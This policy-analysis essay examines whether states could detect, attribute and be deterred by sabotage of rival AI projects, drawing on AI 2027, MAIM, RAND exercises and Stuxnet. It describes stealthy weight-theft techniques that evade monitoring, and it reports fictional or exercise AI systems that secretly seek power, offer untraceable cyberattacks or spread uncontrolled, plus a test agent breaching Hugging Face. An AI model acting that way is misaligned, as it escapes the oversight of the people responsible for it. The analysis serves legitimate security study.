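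The format could accommodate a Chinese side. Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, already adapted it for senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France, who played cabinet members during a crisis caused by criminals misusing an AI model. RAND could have a second group play China's leadership in another room and let both groups' decisions determine what happened in the next turn. An American group that recommended a covert attack would then learn whether the Chinese side noticed it, whom it blamed and how it responded. It would be hard to find people who could play Chinese leaders convincingly.

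## Would the victim know who did it?

If RAND put a Chinese team in a second room, that team would have to work out whether someone had attacked its AI project or something had broken before it could respond to a covert American attack. It would also have to establish who was responsible, how sure the investigators were, and whether the government could prove it to anyone else.

A laboratory may find an intruder's software on its servers without knowing who put it there. A government may learn the culprit's name from a spy in the rival's intelligence service, but be unable to publish the evidence without exposing the spy. How sure the government needs to be depends on how it plans to respond. A president who is only 60% sure might complain privately to Beijing, but should want much better evidence before bombing a data centre. To persuade allies to join in sanctions, the president would also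 need evidence that other governments could examine.

### Why some attacks look like accidents

Covert sabotage of a training run is the hardest kind of attack to recognise. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that training runs are non-deterministic (the same code and data do not produce exactly the same model twice) and that their results are hard to predict even without bugs. If a model performs poorly, its developers have no untouched run to compare it with, and they may blame the data, the design or bad luck. Repeating the run could take months and would still give a slightly different result.

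Sabotage could also be mistaken for ordinary hardware failure. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest making chips fail more often, or disrupting the software that deals with faulty ones. Such failures are already common in large training runs. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or almost eight a day.

Suppose a saboteur added one interruption every ten days to a run like that. Only about one in 80 interruptions would then be deliberate. If investigators recognised 90% of the deliberate interruptions but mistook 5% of the ordinary ones for sabotage, fewer than one in five of their alarms would be correct.

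Engineers are more likely to discover sabotage through an altered file, an unexplained login or an informer than through the failures it causes. Hendrycks and colleagues expect insiders to do some of the work, including people acting under extortion, and an insider's login looks normal. Even if the victim catches the employee, it may not learn which government ordered the attack.

Theft of weights leaves clearer traces, since a transfer of terabytes of data out of a building is unlikely to be an accident. A missile strike is obviously an attack, and early-warning satellites can detect the launch of a long-range missile, so the victim would usually know where it came from. Drones are harder to trace, since a small team could launch them from a truck near the target.

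| Act | Would the victim recognise an attack? | Would it know who was responsible? |
|---|---|---|
| Covert sabotage of training | Perhaps never | Probably not, without a spy or an informer |
| Theft of algorithmic secrets | Often not | Only if it caught the spy or hacker |
| Theft of weights | Probably, within hours or weeks | It would soon suspect a state, but might need longer to say which |
| Open cyberattack | At once | It would have suspects, but proof could take months |
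| Missile strike | At once | Usually within minutes |

### The same-morning discovery in AI 2027

In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain discovers the theft of Agent-2 on the morning it happens, and the signs of a state operation are "unmistakable". Yet Kokotajlo and colleagues describe a theft designed to avoid quick discovery. The thieves use an insider's administrator credentials to copy the three-terabyte file in pieces from about 25 servers, keeping each server below one gigabyte a second. They finish in less than two hours. Spread evenly over two hours, the transfer would use less than half of one per cent of the data centre's outgoing capacity of about 100 gigabytes a second.

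Kokotajlo and colleagues also suppose that the thieves fool or disable the live monitoring, although in the main story a monitoring system catches the transfer. Quick discovery is possible under these conditions but far from certain. In Veld's later scenario, nobody at OpenBrain notices the theft of Agent-4.

Specialists whom Dean polled for the story's security supplement were less optimistic. Ten workshop participants estimated a 46.9% chance that the US government would find out within a month if a state stole frontier weights from the United States in 2027. Dean raised this slightly because the government in the story is more involved with AI companies, and assumed that it would find out within four weeks. Ten guesses cannot support such an exact figure, and a company might notice a theft before the government heard of it. Even so, if these specialists are roughly right, the White House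 in the story is lucky to learn of the theft so soon.

The poll question was about discovering a theft, which is easier than working out which state committed it. In *AI 2027*, signs of a state operation would narrow the suspects to a few countries, but Russia is also trying to steal Agent-2 at the time, and the thieves disguise the file's route to China. The President still retaliates against DeepCent, and the story does not explain how the White House rules out Russia. China is the natural suspect because it has a leading AI company that could use the model, but this motive is weaker evidence than tracing the file to Beijing would be.

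Dean expects both countries to hide their sabotage at first, because a hidden bug can hold a rival back for weeks or months. He expects them to care less about concealment later, because relations will already be bad. But in the race ending of AI 2027, Agent-5 presents secrecy as an advantage. In November 2027, it gives OpenBrain a list of things it could do with more freedom, including "untraceable cyberattacks on China". Agent-5 is secretly seeking power, so even within the story, its claim is meant to persuade and may not be honest.

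An untraceable attack could still arouse suspicion. China would know that the United States had the skill and the motive, and might blame it for any serious failure at DeepCent, even one with an ordinary cause. The United States would find it very hard to prove its innocence, because a lack of evidence would also be consistent with an untraceable attack.

### What MAIM assumes

Hendrycks and colleagues value cyberattacks that leave few signs of intrusion, because these could severely disrupt a project with "minimal diplomatic fallout". They compare covert sabotage to Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges. But they also want each side's readiness to attack to be common knowledge, so that nobody misreads an attack and escalates needlessly. These aims are hard to combine, because an attack that passes for a fault doesn't warn anyone.

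A government could threaten sabotage publicly but keep each attack secret. Its rival would then suspect sabotage whenever a training run went badly. That suspicion might deter the rival from racing, as Hendrycks and Khoja expect, but the rival would also suspect sabotage after real accidents. If its project had eight hardware failures a day, it could make that mistake often.

Hendrycks and colleagues give an example escalation ladder that puts theft of model weights on the same step as covert damage to training, below open attacks such as deleting code. The two acts may be similarly severe, but a victim could notice the theft within hours and never notice the damage. Even if two governments agreed on this ladder, only the theft would work as a signal.

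A victim that knows who attacked it may still be unsure what the attacker intends. CSIS concluded from Red Kraken that disruption at American ports could occupy senior officials while they worked out whether Beijing was sending a signal, preparing for war or already starting one. An attack on a data centre during a Taiwan crisis could cause the same confusion, since it might be an attempt to slow American AI or the first move in an invasion.

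### Robot Insurgency: 26 deaths and no known attacker

RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise put presidential advisers in a crisis in which they could not name the attacker. Smith and colleagues ran it four times over two months, beginning in spring 2025. In the first turn, a cyberattack has killed 26 people in Los Angeles and caused disruption across the United States. It targeted self-driving vehicles, drones, robots and the computers controlling water and power systems. Intelligence reports describe similar attacks around the world, but RAND gave participants no information about who was responsible.

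All four groups discussed likely culprits, and their advice depended on whom they blamed. Participants considered an attack by China an act of war that required a forceful response, partly to stop China from moving elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, the United States might need a broad international coalition, preferably including China. If the attacker was a rogue AI system, the United States would quickly need China's help to lock down networks and stop the system from spreading.

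These responses were incompatible, since the United States could hardly mobilise against China around Taiwan while asking for its close cooperation on a global computer emergency. Participants also feared further attacks while they waited for better evidence. They said that uncertainty about what might come next would push them towards more aggressive responses and preventive action, so advisers could feel the most pressure to act before they knew who was responsible.

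Participants also looked for "no-regret" measures that would make sense whoever was responsible. They suggested strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that an attacker might have compromised, and preparing to neutralise dangerous robots, drones and vehicles. An AI company that suspected sabotage could take similar steps, such as isolating the affected servers, without accusing anyone. These measures would give investigators more time but would not satisfy a president who wanted to punish someone.

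The second turn takes place a week later. The government has confirmed that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack. The agents have spread through computer systems worldwide and begun to take over factories, and nobody knows their goals. All four groups now considered cooperation with China vital. A group that had started a confrontation with China in the first turn would have had to ask for help from the country it had wrongly accused.

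Participants wanted the government to be able to trace an AI agent to its owner quickly and to tell an accident from a deliberate attack. They noted that most people with the necessary skills work for private companies, and that the government would also need information from the owners of the affected networks. In a case of sabotage, much of the evidence would belong to the victim company, which might not want its investors or the government to see how poor its security had been.

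RAND asked participants to consider attribution, but they came up with their incompatible answers themselves, which makes those answers useful evidence. The exercise is a poor guide to how long advisers would wait for the truth, because the scenario revealed it conclusively after a week. The deaths also made it obvious that something was badly wrong, whereas a failed training run might not even prompt a meeting.

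### How long attribution took in 2025 and 2026

In August 2026, the US Justice Department and the FBI announced that they had seized the internet domains of two hacking platforms. The department said a China-based firm ran both and that its clients included China's civilian intelligence agency and military, according to CNA's *US says Chinese hackers broke into Justice Department, NASA, Federal Reserve, Senate* (2026). *Federal authorities disrupt China-backed hacking operation targeting US critical infrastructure* (Jones, 2026) describes the hacking campaign as "yearslong". American officials may have identified the hackers much earlier and quietly watched them, so the delay before a public accusation is only an upper limit on how long attribution took.

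The Justice Department then had to correct its account of what the hackers had done. Two days after the announcement, it issued a revised statement that referred to the high-profile organisations as "targets", which does not necessarily mean the hackers had broken into them, as reported in The News International's *US revises Chinese hack claims after China hits back over ‘state-sponsored’ charges* (2026). The department had prepared the original statement for publication after a long investigation, and a president deciding how to retaliate on the morning of a theft would probably have a less reliable account.

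China rejected the accusation. Its foreign ministry spokesperson, Lin Jian, said the American statement "lacks evidence", according to *China rejects US cyber smear* (Feng 2026), an article in the state-run newspaper Global Times. Lin also recalled China's October 2025 accusation that the US National Security Agency had attacked China's National Time Service Center, and complained that Washington had never responded. China traced that operation back to 2022, about three years before making the accusation. Both governments claim to have proof, but neither has admitted anything.

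Attribution can be faster when the victim or a company has unusually good access to the evidence. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will an AI-enabled cyber-attack, attributed to a state actor, cause significant disruption* (2025) cites an espionage campaign in which AI did 80–90% of the work. Anthropic blamed a Chinese state-sponsored group for the campaign in November 2025, about two months after first noticing the activity. The hackers were using Anthropic's own model, Claude, so the company could study their instructions directly. A laboratory whose training run failed would rarely have such good evidence about the attacker.

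Investigators may also identify a tool before they identify its user. In early December 2026, American officials believed that hackers had used an AI framework called ARTEX in intrusions at the CIA, the FBI and the Department of Agriculture, but *China-Linked Hackers Suspected in AI-Assisted Breaches of Federal Agencies* (Bosch, 2026) reports only a suspected link to China. In July 2026, an AI agent broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* (Willison, 2026) recounts that the public learned the source only five days after Hugging Face disclosed the breach, when OpenAI said that the agent was a model undergoing a security test. No state had ordered the attack. A government that assumes a hostile state is behind every sophisticated attack could therefore start a dispute over an accident.

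Most of these cases involve spying, so they are limited evidence about sabotage. The RAND Forecasting Initiative asked whether an AI-enabled attack attributed to a state would significantly disrupt critical infrastructure in a G20 country before July 2026. The answer was no, and the forecasters' final estimate of the chance of a yes had been 4%. A formal assessment by one G20 government or a major security company would have counted as attribution, even if it was not definitive. But the answer would also have been no if everybody had mistaken sabotage for a fault, or if nobody could link it to a state.

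### Which acts each depiction gets right

*AI 2027* is most convincing about theft. A company that monitors its outgoing traffic has a reasonable chance of noticing when someone copies its weights, though algorithmic secrets can leak unnoticed for years. The story's immediate certainty about the culprit is less plausible, since the accusers in the cases above took between two months and several years to name a state in public. A president could still retaliate quickly, because a covert response doesn't require publishing any evidence, but the risk of hitting the wrong country would be greater than the story suggests.

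Robot Insurgency realistically depicts an open cyberattack, in which the damage is obvious but nobody can prove who caused it. The same confusion could follow if servers shut down across OpenBrain late in 2027. The suspects would include China, Russia and OpenBrain's own AI system. The government would need a different response to each, and correctly identifying the culprit within a week would be fast by recent standards.

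Hendrycks and colleagues are right that a saboteur could hide damage to a training run among ordinary failures. This makes covert sabotage attractive to a government that wants to slow a rival without a confrontation, but it also makes it a poor way to warn the rival about a red line. Open cyberattacks and missile strikes would be much clearer warnings, but the victim would find them much harder to ignore.

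## How much time would sabotage gain?

In *AI 2027*, sabotage gains very little time until the last months of 2027. Dean estimates how much each country slows the other, as a percentage of the victim's research progress multiplier:

| | Dec 2026 | Apr 2027 | Aug 2027 | Dec 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **American sabotage slows China by** | 2% | 3% | 10% | 40% |
| **Chinese sabotage slows the United States by** | 1% | 2% | 3% | 5% |

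Both rates are below 1% in 2024 and 2025, and in 2026 the two countries attempt only minor tampering with training data. They try much harder after China steals Agent-2. The United States gains more from sabotage because Chinese AI is much worse at hacking, and the damage to China would be greater without its closed computing zone. Dean tentatively expects defenders to gain the advantage during 2028, so 40% may be close to the peak.

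In a footnote, Dean writes that Chinese sabotage held OpenBrain's multiplier to 25 in August 2027, when it would otherwise have been 27.78. That is a 10% reduction, but the table has 3%, which would mean 25.8 without sabotage. Dean may have mistakenly used the August figure for American sabotage of China. The example also shows that Dean's multipliers already include the effect of sabotage, so DeepCent's multiplier of 200 in December would otherwise have been about 333.

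### A poll of ten specialists

The rates are based partly on a poll about hacking skill, which Dean measures by an AI system's "hacking horizon". A system with a horizon of 24 hours can complete half of the hacking tasks that would take a team of five top professionals 24 hours.

In January 2025, Dean asked ten security specialists to imagine a cyberwar in which China's AI had a horizon of one day. How long would the American horizon have to be for the United States to add at least a month to its lead within three months? Their combined answer was 23.2 days, an advantage of about 23 times. A rival that does only two months' work in three has a slowdown rate of about 33%, so the poll links a 23-fold advantage to a 33% slowdown. In the scenario, the United States has that advantage only near the end of 2027:

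| | Dec 2026 | Apr 2027 | Aug 2027 | Dec 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenBrain's hacking horizon** | 5 hours | 24 hours | 400 hours | 200,000 hours |
| **DeepCent's hacking horizon** | 2 hours | 10 hours | 100 hours | 4,000 hours |
| **American advantage** | 2.5 times | 2.4 times | 4 times | 50 times |

The poll gives some support to the 40% in December, when the advantage is about twice what the specialists thought necessary for 33%. It gives no information about the effect of a smaller advantage, so the 10% in August is Dean's own judgement. The specialists were also comparing AI systems with horizons of days. By December the American horizon is 200,000 hours, or almost 23 years of continuous work by five experts, and a 50-fold advantage might mean something quite different at that level.

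No test supports the 50-fold figure either. Dean begins with Cybench, a set of 40 problems from hacking competitions, and expects OpenBrain's AI to solve all of them by December 2026. Dean assumes that hacking skill rises with the research progress multiplier from then on. The forecast of effective sabotage therefore depends on the forecast of very fast AI research.

If the American advantage grows at a steady percentage rate from fourfold in August to 50-fold in December, it reaches 23-fold in early November, when OpenBrain is about a month from superintelligence. Cyber sabotage becomes effective for the United States when it already has a large lead. China has more reason to attack but weaker AI to do it with.

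### From a percentage to a number of days

If a rival normally works at a constant pace, sabotage that slows it by a fraction *s* for *T* days loses it *s* × *T* days of work. At 10%, the rival loses 3 days over 30 days of sabotage, because it does only 27 days' work in that time. At 40%, it loses 12 days. If the sabotage instead continues until the rival has finished what would normally be 30 days' work, the delay at 40% is 20 days.

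By the same method, China loses about 41 days to sabotage in the scenario between December 2026 and December 2027, 30 of them after August. The United States loses about 10 days, so a year of mutual sabotage adds about a month to the American lead. These figures assume that the rates in Dean's table rise in a straight line between the dates it lists.

Progress in *AI 2027* accelerates because each AI system speeds up the research that produces the next one. Suppose DeepCent's research multiplier is 10 and would double every 30 days without sabotage, but attacks slow its research by 40% for 30 days. On day 30, DeepCent has the AI it would otherwise have had on day 18, and its multiplier is about 15 instead of 20.

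DeepCent is still 12 days late, as it would be at a constant pace. But in those 12 days it would have done about 210 days of research at the human pace, compared with 120 if the multiplier had stayed at 10. After another 60 days of doubling at the same rate, DeepCent is still 12 days late, but those 12 days now equal more than 800 days of human-pace research. Compounding increases the amount of research by which DeepCent is behind without lengthening the delay, provided that the attacks slow all of the research equally.

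Because growth compounds, the 40% reduction also gains less time than it might seem to. If DeepCent's multiplier would have grown at a constant percentage rate from 10 in August to 333 in December, it would have passed 200 about 18 days before the end of that period. Sabotage over those four months would then have gained the United States 18 days, compared with 30 by the constant-pace method. The lower figure fits Dean's definition better. Either gain would usefully extend a lead of two or three months but would not come close to stopping the Chinese project.

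### The delay that MAIM requires

MAIM requires much more from sabotage. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) points out that a successful attack has to forestall smarter-than-human AI. If an attack only delays it by a few weeks, the government has to keep attacking, and each attempt has to work against a victim that now expects it.

At the rates of sabotage in AI 2027, even the six-month delay in Delaney's analysis for IAPS would take a long time to achieve. The United States slows China's progress by 40% in December, and at that rate a six-month delay would take 15 months of continuous sabotage. China slows American progress by only 5%, so it would need ten years. To cause the delay sooner, China would need better hackers than it has in the scenario, or physical attacks.

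Delaney lists several physical methods, starting with deniable ones such as hiring American criminals to cut fibre-optic cables or damage a data centre's connection to the power grid. More severe options include killing leading researchers and firing missiles at data centres. In the most extreme case, China could detonate nuclear weapons high in the atmosphere, creating an electromagnetic pulse that would damage electronics across the United States and set AI back by years. Delaney thinks China is much less likely to use the more severe methods, so the attacks that would cause the longest delays are also the least likely.

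The exercises are vaguer about how long sabotage would delay a rival. In the Two Moonshots exercise that Predd and colleagues ran, a 10% slowdown would add about 40 days to China's 12-month programme, and a 5% slowdown about 19. An adviser might accept a serious risk of retaliation to gain a year but not to gain 19 days, so participants would need an estimate of the delay before they could sensibly recommend sabotage. Turns in Intelligence Rising last about two years, so the game can hardly represent a delay of a few weeks, even though that might decide a very fast race.

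Red Kraken addresses delay most directly. CSIS judged the attacks less by permanent damage than by how much time China could gain while American ports recovered. A delay of a few days mattered in that scenario because of the crisis over Taiwan, but an attacker in an AI race may not know when a short delay would be decisive.

### What a strike would destroy

Physical attacks could do more lasting damage than hacking, and some might be cheap. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* describes a method that could cost as little as $20,000 and put a $2 billion data centre out of action for six months to a year. The method is secret, so outsiders cannot check the estimate. The underlying report, *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), warns that the United States would need years to make the replacement parts at home. China supplies many of them, including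 generators and transformers, and could prolong the outage by delaying deliveries.

Closing one data centre for a year delays a project by less than a year. If a company had five equal sites and lost one, it would still have 80% of its compute and could use it for the most important work. It would also keep its methods and any copies of its weights. Dean expects the weights to take up at most about 10 terabytes, which would fit on one large hard drive. The company's researchers could also keep looking for ways to need fewer chips.

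The victim may also be adding compute quickly. Suppose a country has 100 units and expects to install another 150 over the next year. If a strike destroys 60 units but deliveries continue on schedule, the country is back to 100 in less than five months, although it remains 60 units behind its original plan. An attacker that wanted a longer delay would also have to hit the chip factories, or strike new data centres as they opened.

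Governments could also give the surviving chips to the leading project. In *AI 2027*, the White House's plan to raise OpenBrain's share of world compute from 20% to 50% would give it five-sevenths of the American total. If China destroyed half of every American company's compute and the White House then gave OpenBrain five-sevenths of what remained, OpenBrain would have 25% of the pre-strike world total, up from 20%. The rest of the economy would have less compute, but the project China wanted to stop might speed up.

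China has no such reserve, because DeepCent already uses almost all of the country's compute. China would also have more trouble replacing lost chips. The United States would therefore probably gain more time from a strike than China would, which is another problem for a theory in which each country can stop the other.

### Stuxnet and the attacks on Natanz

No state is publicly known to have delayed a rival's frontier AI project, so the best precedents come from Iran's nuclear programme. Centrifuges enrich uranium by spinning it at very high speed. The Stuxnet worm secretly altered the devices that controlled their speed at Iran's Natanz plant, and may have put 984 of them out of service. Experts still disagree about how much time this gained.

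The German computer security specialist Ralph Langner gave a high estimate. Soon after analysing Stuxnet's code, he told the Jerusalem Post that he expected Iran to need two years to get back on track, and he considered the worm almost as effective as a military strike (Katz, *Stuxnet virus set back Iran's nuclear program by 2 years*).

Press reports added to the impression of a long delay. American officials had said technical problems at Natanz left Iran three to five years from being able to produce a nuclear weapon. An analysis from the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center (2011) describes how some journalists combined this with news of the 984 centrifuges and concluded that cyberattacks had significantly slowed Iran. But the officials were estimating how much time Iran still needed, which might have been nearly as long without Stuxnet.

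The Institute for Science and International Security (2010) was more cautious, concluding that Stuxnet had failed if it was meant to destroy every centrifuge at the plant, but may have succeeded "at least for a while" if it was meant to cause a limited setback that was hard to detect. In a later report, quoted by the Iran Times, the institute found that the worm had delayed the centrifuge programme in 2010 and helped to slow its expansion. Iran had shut down many groups of centrifuges for months, which probably limited further damage. Iran therefore lost some of the time through its own precautions, much as DeepCent loses time by repeatedly testing its training data.

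Barzashka (2013), in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?*, argues that the evidence of Stuxnet's effect is circumstantial and that the 2009 version was neither very effective nor well timed. She even suggests that the worm may have helped Iran. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Did Stuxnet help rather than hinder Iran's nuclear program?*, her reasons are that Iran became more careful about protecting its facilities and could make progress while attracting less attention, because other countries believed it had suffered a major setback. An attacker that overestimated the damage to a rival's AI project could likewise relax too soon.

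Iran's stockpile of low-enriched uranium grew from 839 kilograms in 2008 to 8,271 in 2013, according to the Cato Institute. Stuxnet therefore did not stop enrichment, but it may still have delayed it. If Iran lost two years of production to the worm, at the average rate for that period, the stockpile would have been almost 3,000 kilograms larger without it. The political scientist Jon Lindsay thinks Stuxnet caused at most a temporary fall in the rate of enrichment.

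The evidence fits a delay of some months to part of Iran's nuclear programme better than a two-year setback to all of it. Broken centrifuges did not affect the uranium Iran had already enriched, just as an AI company would keep its methods if it lost its chips. Even a short delay can be valuable if the attacker has a use for it. *The troubling Stuxnet effect*, an opinion article in The Christian Science Monitor, argues that Stuxnet helped delay enrichment long enough for diplomats to negotiate the Iran nuclear deal, although it was not what led the two sides to negotiate.

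Estimates of the delay also differed after a physical attack on Natanz. In April 2021 an explosion knocked out the plant's electrical system. *Heavy damage at Natanz, Iranian enrichment pushed back 9 months, reports say* (Jerenberg, 2021) cited intelligence sources who said it would set back production by at least nine months. JINSA's *Iran's Newest Nuclear Steps Won't Make Up for Delays Caused by Explosion* (2021) put the delay at roughly two months, measured by the time Iran would need to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. Both estimates could be right, because they measured different things. Similarly, an attack might close a data centre for nine months but delay an AI project's next important model by only two.

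Larger attacks appear to gain more time, but there is no agreed estimate of how much. After Israel's 12 days of airstrikes in June 2025, the nuclear expert David Albright was reluctant to say exactly how far the strikes had set back Iran's programme. JNS's *Ensuring Iran never gets the bomb* reports his view that Iran would need "many years" to be able to launch a nuclear warhead. Before the strikes, Iran could have had enough enriched uranium for 22 weapons within five months.

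These cases may underestimate what hackers could do with the help of advanced AI. *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack* (Sulmeyer, 2026) finds that cyber operations have rarely had broad, lasting effects, partly because attackers could not assemble enough experts or confidently predict what an attack would do. Sulmeyer expects AI to remove much of the shortage of experts, which supports Dean's assumption that sabotage becomes more effective as AI improves. But AI will also help defenders, and having more hackers would not necessarily make a rival's recovery time easier to predict.

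### Anthropic's six-week delay

Interrupting AI training can gain little time when other research continues. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced that Anthropic was delaying the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training. *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) used the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress to estimate that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, although Lifland thinks this is slightly too low.

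The estimate is so small because Anthropic's staff can keep running experiments and improving existing models in the meantime, then use what they learned when pretraining begins. By the same reasoning, a saboteur who ruined six weeks of a training run might gain much less than six weeks. To get a longer delay, the saboteur would have to disrupt the experiments too.

One measure in Amodei's essay could have a larger effect than the pause in training that *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) led with. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to develop more capable ones. Lifland estimates that applying this rule throughout the period of rapid progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. With a wait of 60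 to 90 days, the estimated delays are about two months for the first and three and a half to five months for the second. The second delay is longer because the wait applies again to each new model along the way.

A saboteur might be able to cause a similar delay. If DeepCent believed that American hackers had tampered with its models, it might spend two weeks checking each one before using it for research. These checks could gain the United States more time than destroying a single training run, and the hackers would not have to succeed every time, as long as DeepCent kept checking.

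Anthropic's pause is an imperfect guide to an attack on a national project, which could gain far more than two or three days. Anthropic chose what to stop and when, and it kept its staff, chips and models. An attacker would strike at the most damaging moment, and the victim might waste further weeks looking for the fault. If most of the project's compute were at one site, a strike there could halt both experiments and training.

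A national project also has ways to recover that a single company lacks. Its government could take chips from other companies, pay for new data centres and order researchers to work together. An attack would give it a strong reason to do this, whereas a voluntary pause would not. The estimate is also the median of a wide range of results from one model. Because Lifland co-wrote *AI 2027*, the estimate is not an independent check on Dean's slowdown rates.

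Whether a delay is long enough depends on what the attacker wants to do with it. Lifland thinks making the risk from superintelligence very small would take many years of slower development, which probably requires international cooperation. If negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, Lifland would want the United States to develop AI as slowly as it could without losing, and to look for ways to slow China down. At the 40% rate in Dean's forecast, gaining five years would take more than 12 years of uninterrupted sabotage.

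## Would sabotage lead to war?

If each act of sabotage delays a rival by only a few weeks, an attacker that wants a delay of years has to keep attacking, and each attack gives the victim a new reason to retaliate. A missile strike might cause a longer delay but would be harder for the victim to ignore. A government considering either option needs some idea of how far the retaliation would go.

### The case that threats of sabotage are dangerous

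In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, a RAND essay, Mazarr argues that under MAIM the danger would begin before anyone attacked. He expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps, with no obvious point at which to attack, so each government would have to search its rival's research for signs of danger. Mazarr and two RAND colleagues warned that the result could be "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

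Suppose that each country has a 1% chance each month of wrongly concluding that its rival is about to succeed, and that it attacks whenever it reaches that conclusion. Over three years, the chance of at least one mistaken attack is about 51%. If better intelligence cut the monthly error rate to 0.1%, that chance would fall to about 7%.

Because MAIM requires a government to act before its rival's project is finished, Mazarr regards it as the reverse of Cold War deterrence, in which neither side could gain by striking first. A government facing such a deadline cannot wait for better information, as it could if it were able to retaliate later.

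*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) describes other ways a race could turn violent. RAND and Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, commissioned the volume's five essays. In one of them, Karl Mueller explains why retaliation in kind might not deter a country that is losing. If China damaged American AI and the United States did the same to Chinese AI, China might consider this a good exchange, like giving up a rook for a queen in chess. To deter China, the United States would have to threaten something worse than damage to Chinese AI. If the threat failed and Washington carried it out, the conflict would immediately grow beyond the original attack.

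The AI policy researcher Miles Brundage is more concerned about time pressure. A government might believe that its rival was about to build AI that could neutralise its nuclear weapons, and feel compelled to strike first on incomplete information. The United States and the Soviet Union had years to develop ideas about deterrence and establish regular contact between their armed forces, but AI could change the strategic situation within weeks or months. Brundage also describes a "flash war", in which automated systems react to one another faster than people can intervene. Such a war might start if software automatically hacked back after suspected sabotage.

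Sarah Kreps thinks the most dangerous period is before AGI arrives, when governments are unsure what their rivals can do. Similar uncertainty between 1945 and 1962 contributed to repeated crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. Kreps therefore favours fast development that other countries can observe. If Kreps is right, even successful sabotage could be dangerous, because slowing the race would prolong the uncertain period and covert attacks would make each country's progress harder to judge.

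Mazarr also doubts that governments would believe the threat, because without using nuclear weapons, neither country could hit the hundreds of targets that make up the other's AI industry. This doubt doesn't necessarily contradict the warning about a hair trigger, since leaders might dismiss the threat in calm periods and still fear an attack in a crisis. An attack could also start a war without doing much damage to the victim's AI.

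Frelinger and Mueller want the United States to reduce the temptation to attack by making its AI industry more resilient, and to develop ways of countering an enemy's AI-enabled forces as those forces change. Under a similar proposal from Mazarr, Washington would promise not to attack Chinese AI, watch Chinese progress closely and keep investing to avoid falling behind. It would also hide, disperse and defend its data centres, and prepare the rest of society for harmful uses of AI.

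Mazarr accepts that China and the United States trust each other too little for promises alone to work. Resilience also has a limit because, as Mueller points out, attackers do not need a good chance of success when they lose almost nothing by trying. Spreading data centres across a country could make a missile strike look pointless without discouraging hackers, who can try again.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that governments will want to sabotage a threatening project whatever strategists recommend, and that MAIM turns this impulse into deterrence, so neither side needs to attack. This is persuasive for a large project that both sides can see, but less so for the gradual progress that Mazarr expects. A country can keep advancing without visibly crossing a line, and its rival must then either attack without clear evidence or let its threat of sabotage lapse.

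### Why two nuclear powers might hold back

The political scientist James Fearon doubts that AGI would give any country the kind of power that makes sabotage seem necessary. To disarm a nuclear rival, the United States would have to find and destroy nearly all of its weapons at once, using a plan it could never test in real conditions. The rival could move its launchers unpredictably and build decoys. Even a perfect missile shield would not stop smuggled bombs or underwater drones. Fearon concludes that a country with AGI still could not safely invade a well-prepared nuclear power, or force it to give way on anything it considered vital.

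Chinese leaders who accepted this would have much less reason to attack American AI. But they might still fear being overthrown. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, China's leader understands that American AI could make this easy, and nuclear weapons might not prevent it. Fearon considers it fanciful that AI could persuade most of a population of whatever its owner wanted, and thinks AI propaganda is more likely to increase distrust and division. That could still worry a government that already feared losing power.

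Fearon thinks better hacking could make war slightly less likely. A general who suspects that enemy hackers are inside the army's networks cannot be confident that a complicated operation will work, and so has a reason not to start one. This applies only if the two sides have roughly equal hacking abilities. In Dean's forecast, American AI has a 50-fold advantage in hacking by December 2027, so American generals would have much less reason for caution than Chinese ones.

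Mueller notes that wars between states are rare, and sees no clear reason for deterrence to work less well in disputes about AI unless leaders come to believe that AI has made the world much more dangerous. He also co-wrote the July 2025 article "Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War, and Why It Probably Won't". China might be content to let the United States build AGI first, spy on the results and focus on using them better. Sabotage would then hurt China by delaying the research it hoped to copy.

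Limited attacks are harder to deter than a major war. Both countries' nuclear and conventional forces discourage large strikes, but an attack below some threshold carries little risk of a nuclear response, and neither side can be sure where that threshold is. A government may choose a small attack because it seems to require few resources, carry little risk or be easy to deny, and Mueller warns that a small war can grow into a big one. Leaders also act on their beliefs, even mistaken ones. Japan went to war with the United States in 1941 out of strategic desperation, and Mueller finds it plausible that Chinese leaders facing a decisive defeat in AI would feel similarly desperate.

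*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that a race would add to existing tensions and make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to become a war. A war over Taiwan that began for other reasons could also lead either country to attack the other's data centres. Any later count of wars involving attacks on AI would have to distinguish wars that the race helped cause from those that started for other reasons.

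### The payoffs behind Root's result

Root's model shows how two governments could end up attacking each other even though both would prefer peace. Its first version is a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each government does better by choosing sabotage, whatever its rival does.

A larger gain from cooperation would not necessarily change the result. Suppose again that a country gets 3 if both hold back, 4 if it attacks alone, 1 if both attack, and 0 if only its rival attacks. Raising the value of cooperation from 3 to 3.9 would change nothing, because attacking alone would still yield 4. If the value rose to 5, a country that expected its rival to hold back would do the same.

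Root then adds "wonder weapons", which an AGI breakthrough might make possible. In the invented example, a country that attacked alone might now get 10, because it could be the only one with such a weapon, while a country that held back under attack might get −10. Each country would then have a reason to cooperate only if cooperation were worth more than 10.

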